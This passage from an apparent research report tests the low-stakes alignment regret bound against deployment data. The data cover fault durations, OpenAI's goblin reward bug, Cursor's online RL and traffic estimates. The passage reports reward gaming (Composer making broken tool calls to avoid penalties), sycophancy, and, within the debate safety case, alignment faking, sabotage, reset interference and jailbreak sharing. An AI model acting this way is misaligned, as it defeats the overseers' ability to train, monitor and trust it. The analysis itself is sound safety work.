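The conditions for a quick correction were nearly ideal, since the previous weights were available and hundreds of millions of people were using the faulty ones. OpenAI's own tests before launch had been less effective at catching the fault. The update generally did well on automated evaluations, but none of them specifically checked for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

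### Faults that took weeks to find

Rarer faults can last much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the company's serving systems that began to degrade Claude's answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The table shows how long each fault lasted. One of the 2025 bugs has two rows because Anthropic removed it from different models on different dates.

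| Fault | Began | Removed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 16 September (18 September on Amazon Bedrock) | 42 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token sometimes dropped, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | about 10 |
| The same bug, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | about 18 |
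| Claude Code reasoning less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The median is 15 days, about a fifth of the 71-day median interval between releases. It is probably too optimistic for faults in general, because a company can only write a postmortem about a fault it has found.

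The routing error lasted longest but affected few requests for most of that time. It began with 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which over the first 24 days adds up to about a fifth of one day's traffic. On 29 August a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the share had stayed at that peak from 29 August to 16 September, the whole error would have affected about three days' worth of requests. The real figure must be much lower.

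A low share also made the error harder to notice. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations where users saw the faults, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. The routing fix was ready on 4 September but took another 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own platform.

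The harm was also unevenly spread. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one misrouted request, a user's follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than average.

The 2026 faults took time to correct for other reasons. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users complained soon afterwards, and the cause was clear. Anthropic first redesigned the controls so that people could see how to raise the setting, but most users didn't change it. The company restored the old default after 34 days, most of which it had spent deciding what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 was the newest Opus model for 70 days, so the lower setting affected it for about half that time.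 At the 70 to 190 million tool calls a day estimated earlier for Claude Code, 34 days amount to 2.4 to 6.5 billion calls, although the daily number was probably lower in March because use was growing.

Diagnosis was the slow stage in fixing the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and took more than a week. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the history so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic meant to clear it once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

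A company can change a prompt in minutes, and the change can introduce a fault just as quickly. Anthropic added the length limit, an instruction to keep answers short, because Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. Weeks of internal testing found no problem, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it.

None of these faults was in the weights, so a new model version would not necessarily have removed them. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with the harmful length limit already in place.

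### When the fault is in the weights

Retraining can take longer than the interval between releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed the increase but didn't find it alarming. It found the cause only after GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned goblins and similar creatures even more often.

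The cause was a reward used in training the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By these figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

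OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but a third of the model's mentions of goblins had come in answers that didn't use it. Training had applied the reward that encouraged them only to Nerdy answers, yet the habit spread to ordinary answers. Later training then reused model-written text that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting and still used the words more often than GPT-5.4.

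OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. For Codex, it added an instruction to suppress the goblins and published a command that lets users remove that instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 238 days after GPT-5.1, was apparently the first flagship that OpenAI could have trained without the faulty reward from the start. At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT handled almost 600 billion in that time. Smaller updates may have reduced the habit sooner, but counting only one version's decisions can still underestimate k for a fault like this.

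OpenAI also updates models between named releases. On 3 October 2025, 57 days after GPT-5 came out, it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The update reduced the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). If the update changed the weights, as seems likely, the estimated 185 billion responses from GPT-5's default model came from at least two versions, with about 108 billion before the change and 77 billion after it.

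Retraining can also improve one behaviour while making another worse. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna that free ChatGPT users had been using for 22 days with a less flattering one under the same name. The new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). It scored 48.2 out of 100 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, compared with 50.4 for the old version.

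An update may not reach every product that uses a model, either. When OpenAI introduced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT conversations in August 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). If the new weights had corrected a fault, those two products would still have had it.

### Models retrained on live use

The coding company Cursor comes much closer to the process that the theory describes. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a newly trained set of weights) and collect the data for the next training step. The number of decisions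 per update is therefore:

400 million × 1.5 ÷ 24 = 25 million

400 million × 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 33 million

These are averages, and a cycle during busy hours would include more. If Cursor replaced the model every 71 days instead, each version would handle about 28 billion requests, roughly a thousand times as many.

The method is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

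0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method requires suggestions generated by the weights it is about to adjust. After each adjustment, the old data comes from a different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new weights to get fresh data.

Cursor could have filtered out bad suggestions instead. A programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, in 2022 found that a small separate model scored each situation on 11 features, and Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Jain explains that Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

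By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its model for coding agents. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It deploys the new checkpoint if tests show no significant regression. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

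The post doesn't include how many requests Composer handles. If each cycle uses 5 billion tokens, that could mean 250,000 requests at 20,000 tokens each, or about 16 million actions at 320 tokens each if Cursor counts only the text that Composer writes. Either figure would be too low if Cursor trains on only a sample of its traffic.

Frequent updates shorten the delay, but the model still learns whatever the reward favours. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor saw through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. Both were failures of the training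 objective, a problem that Christiano said remains even when the stakes are low. The flattering GPT-4o had a similar origin, since OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Retraining also can't be faster than the feedback it depends on. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Some faults take even longer to appear. If a user keeps a working edit that contains a security hole, and nobody discovers the hole for three months, the edit counts as a success in the next five-hour update and in the hundreds of updates that follow before the discovery.

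## What the estimates do to the regret bound

Cursor's Tab model makes about 25 million decisions between updates, and a popular version that serves until the next release makes 10¹¹ or more. These are values of k, the latency in Christiano's bound ρk√T. Read literally, the bound at k = 10¹¹ is larger than any loss the model could cause, so it guarantees nothing. Research on delayed feedback gives a tighter bound, in which the average loss depends on the number of updates. None of this research uses traffic figures from AI companies, so the message counts and sums of money in the formulas below are calculated from this report's earlier estimates.

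### The argument when retraining is immediate

Christiano works through the case k = 1, in which the developer retrains after every decision. In slightly simplified notation, let V₀ be the expected utility if an aligned model makes every decision. Let V₁ be the expected utility if the real model makes the first decision and an aligned model makes all the others. V₂ hands the first two decisions to the real model, and so on up to V_T, where the real model makes all T. Regret is the difference between the two ends of this series, which can be written as a sum:

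V₀ − V_T = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T)

All the terms between the first and the last cancel. Each bracket compares two futures that share the same past, differ in a single decision, and have an aligned model in charge afterwards. The bracket is therefore the loss from that decision, which is at most ρ by definition.

Suppose an assistant makes three decisions about office supplies, and an aligned model would have produced $100 of value. The assistant first orders the wrong paper, which costs $2 to send back, so V₁ is $98. Its second decision is correct. Its third misses a $1 discount, so V₃ is $97. The regret is $3, the sum of the three costs. The wrong order counts as $2 rather than the full price of the paper because an aligned model would then return it. If the real assistant doesn't return it, that failure is a later decision with its own cost. So ρ is small where mistakes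 are cheap to undo.

This turns one long problem into T short ones, which online learning has a standard way to handle. After each decision, gradient descent works out which change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If the losses are convex, the textbook result is:

regret ≤ D² ÷ 2η + ηG²T ÷ 2

D is the distance from the starting weights to the aligned model's weights, G is the steepest slope the loss can have, and η (eta) is the step size. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. This rules out separate valleys where the method could get stuck. Whenever the model does much worse than the aligned model, the next step moves its weights closer to the aligned model's weights. Since the distance can't fall below zero, the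 model can't do much worse for long.

The first term is large when steps are small, because the model takes a long time to reach its target, and the second is large when steps are large, because each example moves the model too far. Setting η = D ÷ (G√T) minimizes their sum by making the two terms equal, which gives a total of DG√T. For the simplest losses, DG is proportional to ρ, so regret is of order ρ√T.

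A developer that starts from a model already close to an aligned one has a small D and therefore a better bound. A bound that uses only ρ has to cover the worst possible starting model.

The derivation assumes that the developer can measure the utility of each decision. Christiano concedes that nobody can, since the right choice may depend on facts that only emerge years later. He settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what is known at the time.

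### The gap for neural networks

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best weights, this limits the aligned model as well as the real one, so the real model should be compared with the best model that training can find. He also says that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this explanation is most of what the bound needs. The experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with the theory.

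A second gap is that regret is usually measured against one fixed benchmark, while Christiano's aligned model improves along with the real one. He thinks that similar methods could handle a moving benchmark, or that comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training would be good enough, though he expects that to be harder to prove.

These are reasons to think that a retrained model will keep improving on the inputs it receives, but they give little indication of how fast. The square root in the bound specifies a rate of improvement, which no one has proved for networks like those behind ChatGPT. The percentages below are therefore what the theory would guarantee if neural networks behaved like convex problems.

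### When k is 100 billion

A model can lose at most ρ on each decision, so its regret over T decisions is at most ρT even if it never learns anything. The literal formula ρk√T gives a useful bound only if it is lower than ρT, which requires k to be less than √T.

Take a service that makes 10¹² decisions in a year with ten versions, so that k is 10¹¹. The square root of T is a million, and the formula gives:

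ρ × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = ρ × 10¹⁷

The bound is 100,000 times the most the service could lose, which is ρ × 10¹², so it doesn't rule out any possible loss. The formula would give an informative bound only if the model's weights were updated at least once every million decisions. At the 29,000 messages a second that ChatGPT received in mid-2025, that would mean new weights about every 35 seconds.

Christiano points out that the bound grows more slowly than T, so the shortfall becomes small if deployment goes on long enough. With k fixed at 10¹¹, that requires k² = 10²² decisions, or 10¹¹ versions, which would take about 19 billion years at one version every 71 days. Even Cursor's Tab model would need more than 4,000 years.

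The formula's value also depends on the unit we count, which suggests that T shouldn't count decisions at all. Suppose we count tokens instead of responses, with 300 tokens to a response, and divide the stakes of each response equally among its tokens. T and k become 300 times larger and ρ becomes 300 times smaller, so ρk√T rises by a factor of √300, or about 17, even though nothing in the world has changed.

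### Delayed feedback and limited updates

*On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002), which predates the low-stakes argument, showed that the best strategy for a forecaster that sees each outcome only after a fixed delay is to run several independent forecasters in rotation. With three forecasters, A makes decisions 1, 4 and 7, B makes 2, 5 and 8, and C makes 3, 6 and 9. The result of each of A's decisions arrives before its next turn, so A can work as if there were no delay.

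Each of the k forecasters makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k). Adding them up gives:

k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, explain why no method can do better in the worst case when the learner sees the full loss. An opponent can keep the losses the same for k decisions and then change them, so that each lesson arrives just as it stops being useful. (A provider wouldn't need 100 billion copies of its model. The same paper cites a result that a single learner with suitably slowed-down steps achieves the same rate.)

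Joulani and colleagues extended the strategy to delays that vary, as they do in real services. Their algorithm starts a new forecaster whenever all the existing ones are waiting for feedback, so its regret depends on the largest number of decisions awaiting feedback at once. If the delays are random, that number is close to the average delay, measured in decisions. Suppose a service makes a billion decisions a day, and 99% of the feedback arrives after an hour and 1% after 90 days. The average delay is 0.94 days, so about 940 million decisions are waiting at any time. If all the feedback took 90 days, 90 billion would be waiting and the bound would be about ten times higher.

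But this result requires the delay to be independent of what the model decided. In coding, feedback is more likely to be slow for the worst decisions, such as those that leave security holes.

Changes based on feedback usually have to wait for the next version of a deployed model. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) studied this restriction in *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization*. Their learner makes T decisions but can use at most n different settings, one after another. They proved that its regret is of order T/√n, or ρT/√n when the stakes are ρ.

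The learner can achieve this rate by dividing the T decisions into n equal blocks, keeping its settings fixed within each block, and then taking one gradient step using the whole block's losses. This is an ordinary online problem with n rounds in which each round counts T/n times as much, so the regret is of order ρ(T/n)√n = ρT/√n.

The proof that no method does better also uses an imagined opponent, who repeats the same loss for as long as the learner's settings stay fixed. When the settings change, the opponent switches to a new loss that the learner again handles no better than average, and that is at right angles to the sum of all earlier losses. By Pythagoras' theorem, n such blocks of T/n losses have a sum of length T/√n. The learner gained nothing, while a single fixed setting chosen in hindsight could have gained T/√n.

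With n versions that each make k decisions, T is nk, and the results for delay and for limited updates are the same:

ρT/√n = ρ√(kT)

Christiano's formula matches them if T counts retraining rounds instead of decisions. Each of the n rounds puts ρk at stake, so his bound becomes ρk√n, and substituting n = T/k gives ρ√(kT) again. His post defines T as the number of inputs, but he derived only the case k = 1, where rounds and decisions are the same, and remarked that larger values of k should work in basically the same way. Counting rounds also fits his description of ρk as the damage that AI systems can do before retraining.

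### What more frequent updates buy

Dividing ρT/√n by T gives an average regret of ρ/√n per decision, which doesn't depend on the number of decisions. A service with a hundred users and a service with a billion therefore have the same average guarantee if they update equally often, although the larger one's total loss can be ten million times as high.

| Time between updates | Updates a year | Average regret, as a share of ρ (calculated) |
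|---|---|---|
| 71 days (median interval between releases) | 5 | 44% |
| 5 weeks | 10 | 32% |
| 1 week | 52 | 14% |
| 1 day | 365 | 5% |
| 5 hours (Cursor's Composer) | 1,752 | 2.4% |
| 2 hours (Cursor's Tab) | 4,380 | 1.5% |

These percentages omit constants. In the setting that Chen and colleagues analysed most precisely, with linear losses and at least two adjustable numbers, the true figures are half as large. The percentages are upper limits for an opponent who always chooses the most damaging input, so they don't estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong.

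With ten updates a year the guarantee is weak, since the average regret per decision could be as high as a third of the maximum possible. More frequent updates lower this limit slowly. Halving it takes four times as many updates, and going from ten a year to one every two hours, a 438-fold increase, lowers it by a factor of 21.

The unit of decision no longer affects the bound by itself, either. If we split every decision into m parts, k and T both grow by a factor of m, and so does √(kT). The bound stays the same if each part has stakes of ρ/m. That assumption is reasonable for the words in an essay, since each contributes a little to its quality. It fails for harm that can happen only once per task, such as deleting a given file, so the task is the better unit for such harm.

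### How small the stakes have to be

The damage that a version can do before it is replaced is at most ρk. If society, or the provider, can tolerate a loss of L over that time, then ρ can be at most L/k. With a tolerable loss of $10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 10¹¹ decisions:

$10 billion ÷ 10¹¹ = 10 cents

| Case | Decisions before the correction | Stakes allowed per decision (calculated) |
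|---|---|---|
| API model, high end of the range | 10¹² requests | 1 cent |
| ChatGPT's default, autumn 2025 | 185 billion responses | 5 cents |
| Model behind a leading coding agent | 22.5 billion tool calls | 44 cents |
| The same model, counted in tasks | 560 million tasks | $18 |
| Flattering GPT-4o, until the rollback | 7 billion messages | $1.43 |
| Cursor's Tab model | 25 to 33 million requests | $300 to $400 |

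The limit in the last row is generous, because a company of Cursor's size presumably couldn't absorb a $10 billion loss. If it could absorb only $10 million, the limit for Tab would be 30 to 40 cents.

Someone who earns $10 an hour loses ten cents to an answer that wastes 36 seconds of their time. Many ordinary mistakes cost more, such as a wrong figure in a tax return or a bug that takes an afternoon to find. By this test, the low-stakes condition doesn't hold for a general-purpose model that serves hundreds of millions of people for months.

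The test is severe because it assumes that the version could do its worst on every response. A real fault affects only some of them. If a version goes wrong on 1% of its responses, the same $10 billion allows $10 per faulty response, and at one in 10,000 it allows $1,000. On this looser reading, k can be large as long as the faulty share is small, but someone has to establish that the share is small, and that it will stay small on inputs the model hasn't met yet. (The calculation also says nothing about single decisions with very large stakes, where one error could use up the whole allowance.)

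Losses from successive versions also accumulate. For a service that makes 10¹² decisions a year and can tolerate $10 billion of regret over that year, the formula ρT/√n gives maximum stakes of about 3 cents with ten updates and 19 cents with daily updates. An update every two hours raises the maximum only to about 66 cents, so faster retraining alone would not make the service low-stakes.

### If the inputs stay the same

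The square root of n in the regret bound comes from assuming an opponent who changes the problem whenever the model has learned it. Most ChatGPT users are not trying to do this. If the inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution, the theory gives a much better bound.

Joulani and colleagues found that delay then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The total is of order ρ√T + ρk. With 10¹² decisions and k at 10¹¹, this is about 10% of the maximum, almost all of it from the first 10¹¹ decisions, before any feedback has had an effect. The ρk term is added only once, because what the model learns from the first round remains true in every later round. After ten years the average regret would be 1%, compared with 10% in the worst case with changing inputs.

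A few well-timed updates can do better still. The standard model for this result is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm has an unknown average reward, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked. In the batched version, the learner can change its strategy only a few times, as in a clinical trial where doctors treat one group of patients before designing the next stage. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues solved the two-arm case in *Batched bandit problems* (2015), and Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to any number of arms in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019).

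Gao and colleagues' method tries all the arms equally often in the first batch and drops those whose average reward is clearly lower than the best. It repeats this with the remaining arms in each later batch until the last, when it uses only the arm that has done best. With n batches, the regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−n)), apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of arms. The table compares this with the worst case for 10¹² decisions.

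| Batches or versions | Power of T | Average regret with fixed inputs (calculated) | Average regret in the worst case (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.01% | 71% |
| 3 | 4/7 | 0.0007% | 58% |
| 5 | 16/31 | 0.0002% | 45% |
| One per decision | 1/2 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

With fixed inputs, five batches are nearly as good as a trillion. The number of batches needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, so in practice it hardly grows. Gao and colleagues also proved that choosing batch sizes as results come in is essentially no better than fixing them in advance.

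The benefit of these updates depends on their timing. For three batches and 10¹² decisions, the first batch in the efficient schedule contains about 7 million decisions, the second ends at about 19 billion, and the third contains the rest. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate, the first update would come after four minutes and the second after eight days, with no more for over a year. Updates at equal intervals would lose most of the benefit, since the first version would make 10¹¹ decisions before any update. A provider can get closer to the efficient schedule by releasing a new version to a small fraction of its users first and correcting it before releasing it to everyone else.

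High volume helps in this setting because it supplies more data. A fault that occurs once in 10 million responses appears about 10,000 times in 10¹¹ responses but only about 10 times in 10⁸. The provider of a popular model can therefore find and train on problems that a smaller company would rarely see.

### Why the inputs don't stay the same

New users bring new requests, such as the office work people now give to Codex. New tools change the problem even when the requests are the same, since "tidy up my inbox" is a different task once the model can delete messages.

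Attackers most closely resemble the opponent in the theory. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can share it, and people will use it until it stops working, then look for another. This is almost exactly the strategy in Chen and colleagues' proof, where the opponent repeats one loss while the learner stays fixed and changes it when the learner changes. Regret can be worse than the √n formula suggests. Chen and colleagues cite a result for learners that choose from a finite list of options and can switch only a limited number of times. If the opponent sees each choice before setting the loss, it can force regret proportional to T, so average regret doesn't fall as T grows. An attacker who can test prompts on the deployed model has much of that advantage.

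Attackers send only part of the traffic. If they account for 1% of the decisions and the rest of the inputs are stable, ten updates a year would limit the average regret from attacks to about 0.3% of ρ across all decisions. This simplifies the problem by treating the two kinds of traffic separately, although one set of weights has to handle both. Errors on that 1% may matter more, since attackers choose the requests where a wrong answer does the most harm.

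In a middle case, the provider only chooses among N finished models, for example when it decides whether to restore an old version, and the inputs change but don't react to its choices. Chen and colleagues cite a rate of about T log N ÷ n here when switches are few. With ten candidates, the average regret is about 23% of ρ for ten switches a year and 0.6% for daily ones, again ignoring constants. The guarantee improves in proportion to the number of switches rather than its square root.

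Assuming fixed inputs improves the regret bound but removes much of the reason for the low-stakes argument. Christiano's main claim was that a developer who keeps retraining doesn't need to worry about the difference between past and future decisions. If there were no such difference, the developer could train the model once on a large enough sample, and the latency would hardly matter. The argument is needed when the inputs change, which is also when a large k adds a lot of regret. How much it adds depends on how much the inputs change between one version and the next, and no provider seems to have published that.

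### Grading only some of the decisions

The results so far mostly assume that the learner eventually finds out how good its decisions were. With 10¹¹ responses, nobody can check them all by hand. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, studied a forecaster that learns the right answer only if it asks, and can't ask very often. They found upper and lower bounds that match. For a choice among N candidate models with q graded decisions, the regret is of order:

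ρT√(log N ÷ q)

Average regret depends on the number of grades, not on the fraction of traffic they cover. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 grades give an average regret of about 2.6% of ρ, and a million give 0.26%, whether the service makes a billion decisions or a trillion. With a trillion decisions, a million grades cover one decision in a million. On this account, human grading is a smaller constraint than the update schedule, which limits the guarantee to 32% at ten updates a year.

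The first of two large qualifications is the number of candidates. Training can adjust every weight freely, so every possible setting of the weights is in principle a candidate. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 trillion settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 trillion. The formula would therefore guarantee nothing without more than 11 trillion grades. Real networks learn from far fewer examples than this suggests, so the formula is probably far too pessimistic here, but a better one would require a theory of neural networks that is still missing.

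The standard method randomly selects which decisions get graded, in effect by tossing a weighted coin for each one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead come from users who choose to give them, so they over-represent answers that pleased or annoyed the user and largely miss errors the user didn't notice.

A provider could also be more selective about which decisions it grades. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, describes forecasters that collect an answer mainly when it could change their prediction. In the worst case, they still collect enough answers to keep the regret optimal. When one candidate is better than the others on average, the number of answers collected is roughly the square root of the number of decisions, which is a million for 10¹² decisions.

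Asking before acting is more valuable than asking afterwards. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner that can sometimes find out the best action in advance, and that gets feedback only then. The regret bound is twice the smaller of T√(2 log N ÷ q) and T² log N ÷ q². With 10¹² decisions (T), 1,000 candidates (N) and a query on one decision in a thousand (q = 10⁹), the second expression is about 17 times smaller than the first. Requiring an agent to get approval for some actions works similarly, provided that the person or program asked knows the best action.

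### How the debate safety case uses online training

Buhl and colleagues base their safety case for an AI research agent on four claims. The first is that training by debate has taught the model to play the debate game well. The second is that a model that plays well answers correctly except in a small fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε, during deployment. The fourth is that errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

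The third claim depends on k. The model could behave differently after training, either because it meets new kinds of questions or because it was only pretending to be aligned. Buhl and colleagues respond by continuing the debates and retraining throughout deployment, under the same rules. A real safety case would need evidence that updates are frequent enough to keep the error rate from drifting and that they reach every copy of the model. Because AI systems do the grading, the number of human grades is no longer the limit, but the whole argument then depends on the quality of the debates.

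The sketch also has a version of the bound that allows for imperfect training:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term grows in proportion to T, because errors that debate fails to catch continue however often the developer retrains. If T is counted in rounds only in the first term, and the developer updates the model ten times a year, the first term is 32% of the maximum, so an ε′ of 1% would make little difference. With updates every two hours, the first term falls to 1.5%, which is comparable to the second. If updates were even more frequent, better grading would help more than faster retraining.

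For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They then ask how many bad actions, Z, it would take to sabotage a piece of research without the final checks catching it, and whether the agent could take that many in one run at its error rate. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds for 12 hours and errs once per 1,000 actions on average. It takes 4,320 actions, of which about four are bad. If Z is 20 and errors occur independently, the chance of 20 or more bad actions is about one in 30 million.

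The same error rate produces many more errors at the scale of current deployments. Anthropic's internal agents take at least 32 million actions a day, so one error in 1,000 would mean at least 16,000 bad actions in an average 12 hours. At that rate, a model version that gives 10¹¹ responses would give 100 million bad ones. Almost any Z would be too small if those errors could combine.

This is why the sketch resets the data centre after every run. Buhl and colleagues state that their argument works only if the runs can't coordinate, and they list ways the argument could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. Online training could also make the model more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than the developers calculated. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as an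 action in online learning, which determines k, T and Z.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for giving too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, a central concern of safety cases in other industries. The debate sketch does better than most on this point because it requires training throughout deployment. But a developer that calculated ρk at launch would still have to recalculate it as usage grew. Google's API traffic tripled in nine months, and if the update schedule and average request length had stayed the same, k would have tripled too.

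Buhl and colleagues don't claim that anyone could make the full argument today. They have no reliable way to show that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They also accept that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm. One of their ideas is to have the model propose many actions, and to apply the debate and the training to those proposals before it carries any out. A bad proposal would then provide feedback without doing damage, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

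## How many of the decisions could do lasting harm

The bound uses a single ceiling, ρ, for the harm any decision can do, but the stakes of real decisions vary widely. A clumsy sentence in a summary does almost no harm, but a company can lose its customer records if an agent empties the wrong database.

A sum can replace the ceiling. Christiano's argument splits the total loss into one loss per decision, and each of those is at most the stakes of that particular decision. The damage before retraining is therefore at most the sum of the individual stakes, which can be far below ρk. Suppose an agent makes a billion tool calls, of which 99.2% have stakes of one cent and 0.8% have stakes of $100. The ceiling ρ is then $100, and ρk is $100 billion, but the sum is:

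992 million × $0.01 + 8 million × $100 ≈ $810 million

That is less than a hundredth of ρk, and 99% of it comes from the 0.8% of calls with high stakes. The number of such calls and how often the model gets them wrong matter most.

### The irreversible share

The 0.8% in this example is Anthropic's estimate of the share of tool calls on its API that appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call using the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. Anthropic validated the results against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the API calls. At this rate, a billion tool calls would include 8 million irreversible ones, and the 22.5 billion calls estimated for a version behind a leading coding agent would include 180 million.

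With almost a million calls in the sample, chance would move the share by only about 0.02 percentage points. Mistakes by the classifier matter much more because the share is so small. Suppose Claude recognises 90% of irreversible calls but also mislabels 0.5% of the reversible ones. It would report 0.8% when the true share was 0.34%, and a billion calls would include 3.4 million irreversible ones. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and never mislabelled a reversible one, the true number would be 16 million.

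Claude judged each call separately, so it probably missed some harm that builds up over many calls. For example, if an agent overwrites a few database records every day, each change can be reversed only until the last clean backup expires.

The share of irreversible calls could also rise as agents do more work outside software engineering. Nearly half of the calls came from that field, where people usually keep earlier versions of their files. Suppose 0.2% of coding calls and 1.4% of all other calls are irreversible. If each group makes up half the total, the average is 0.8%. If coding fell to a quarter of the total, the average would rise to 1.1%, even if neither rate changed.

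An irreversible action can be harmless, as most emails to customers are. If an agent gets one irreversible action in 1,000 wrong, a billion tool calls include about 8,000 irreversible mistakes, many of them trivial. Anthropic also had Claude score each call's risk from 1 to 10. Calls that moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, and calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic treats these scores as comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements, so they can't be converted into the dollar values required for ρ.

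### What a clean test result can rule out

A developer can test a model before release, but a test without failures rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p) raised to the power 10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

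A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows 30 million failures in 10¹¹ decisions.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10¹¹ decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 300 |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 |

To lower the limit to one failure, the developer would need to run about three tests for every decision the version will make in service.

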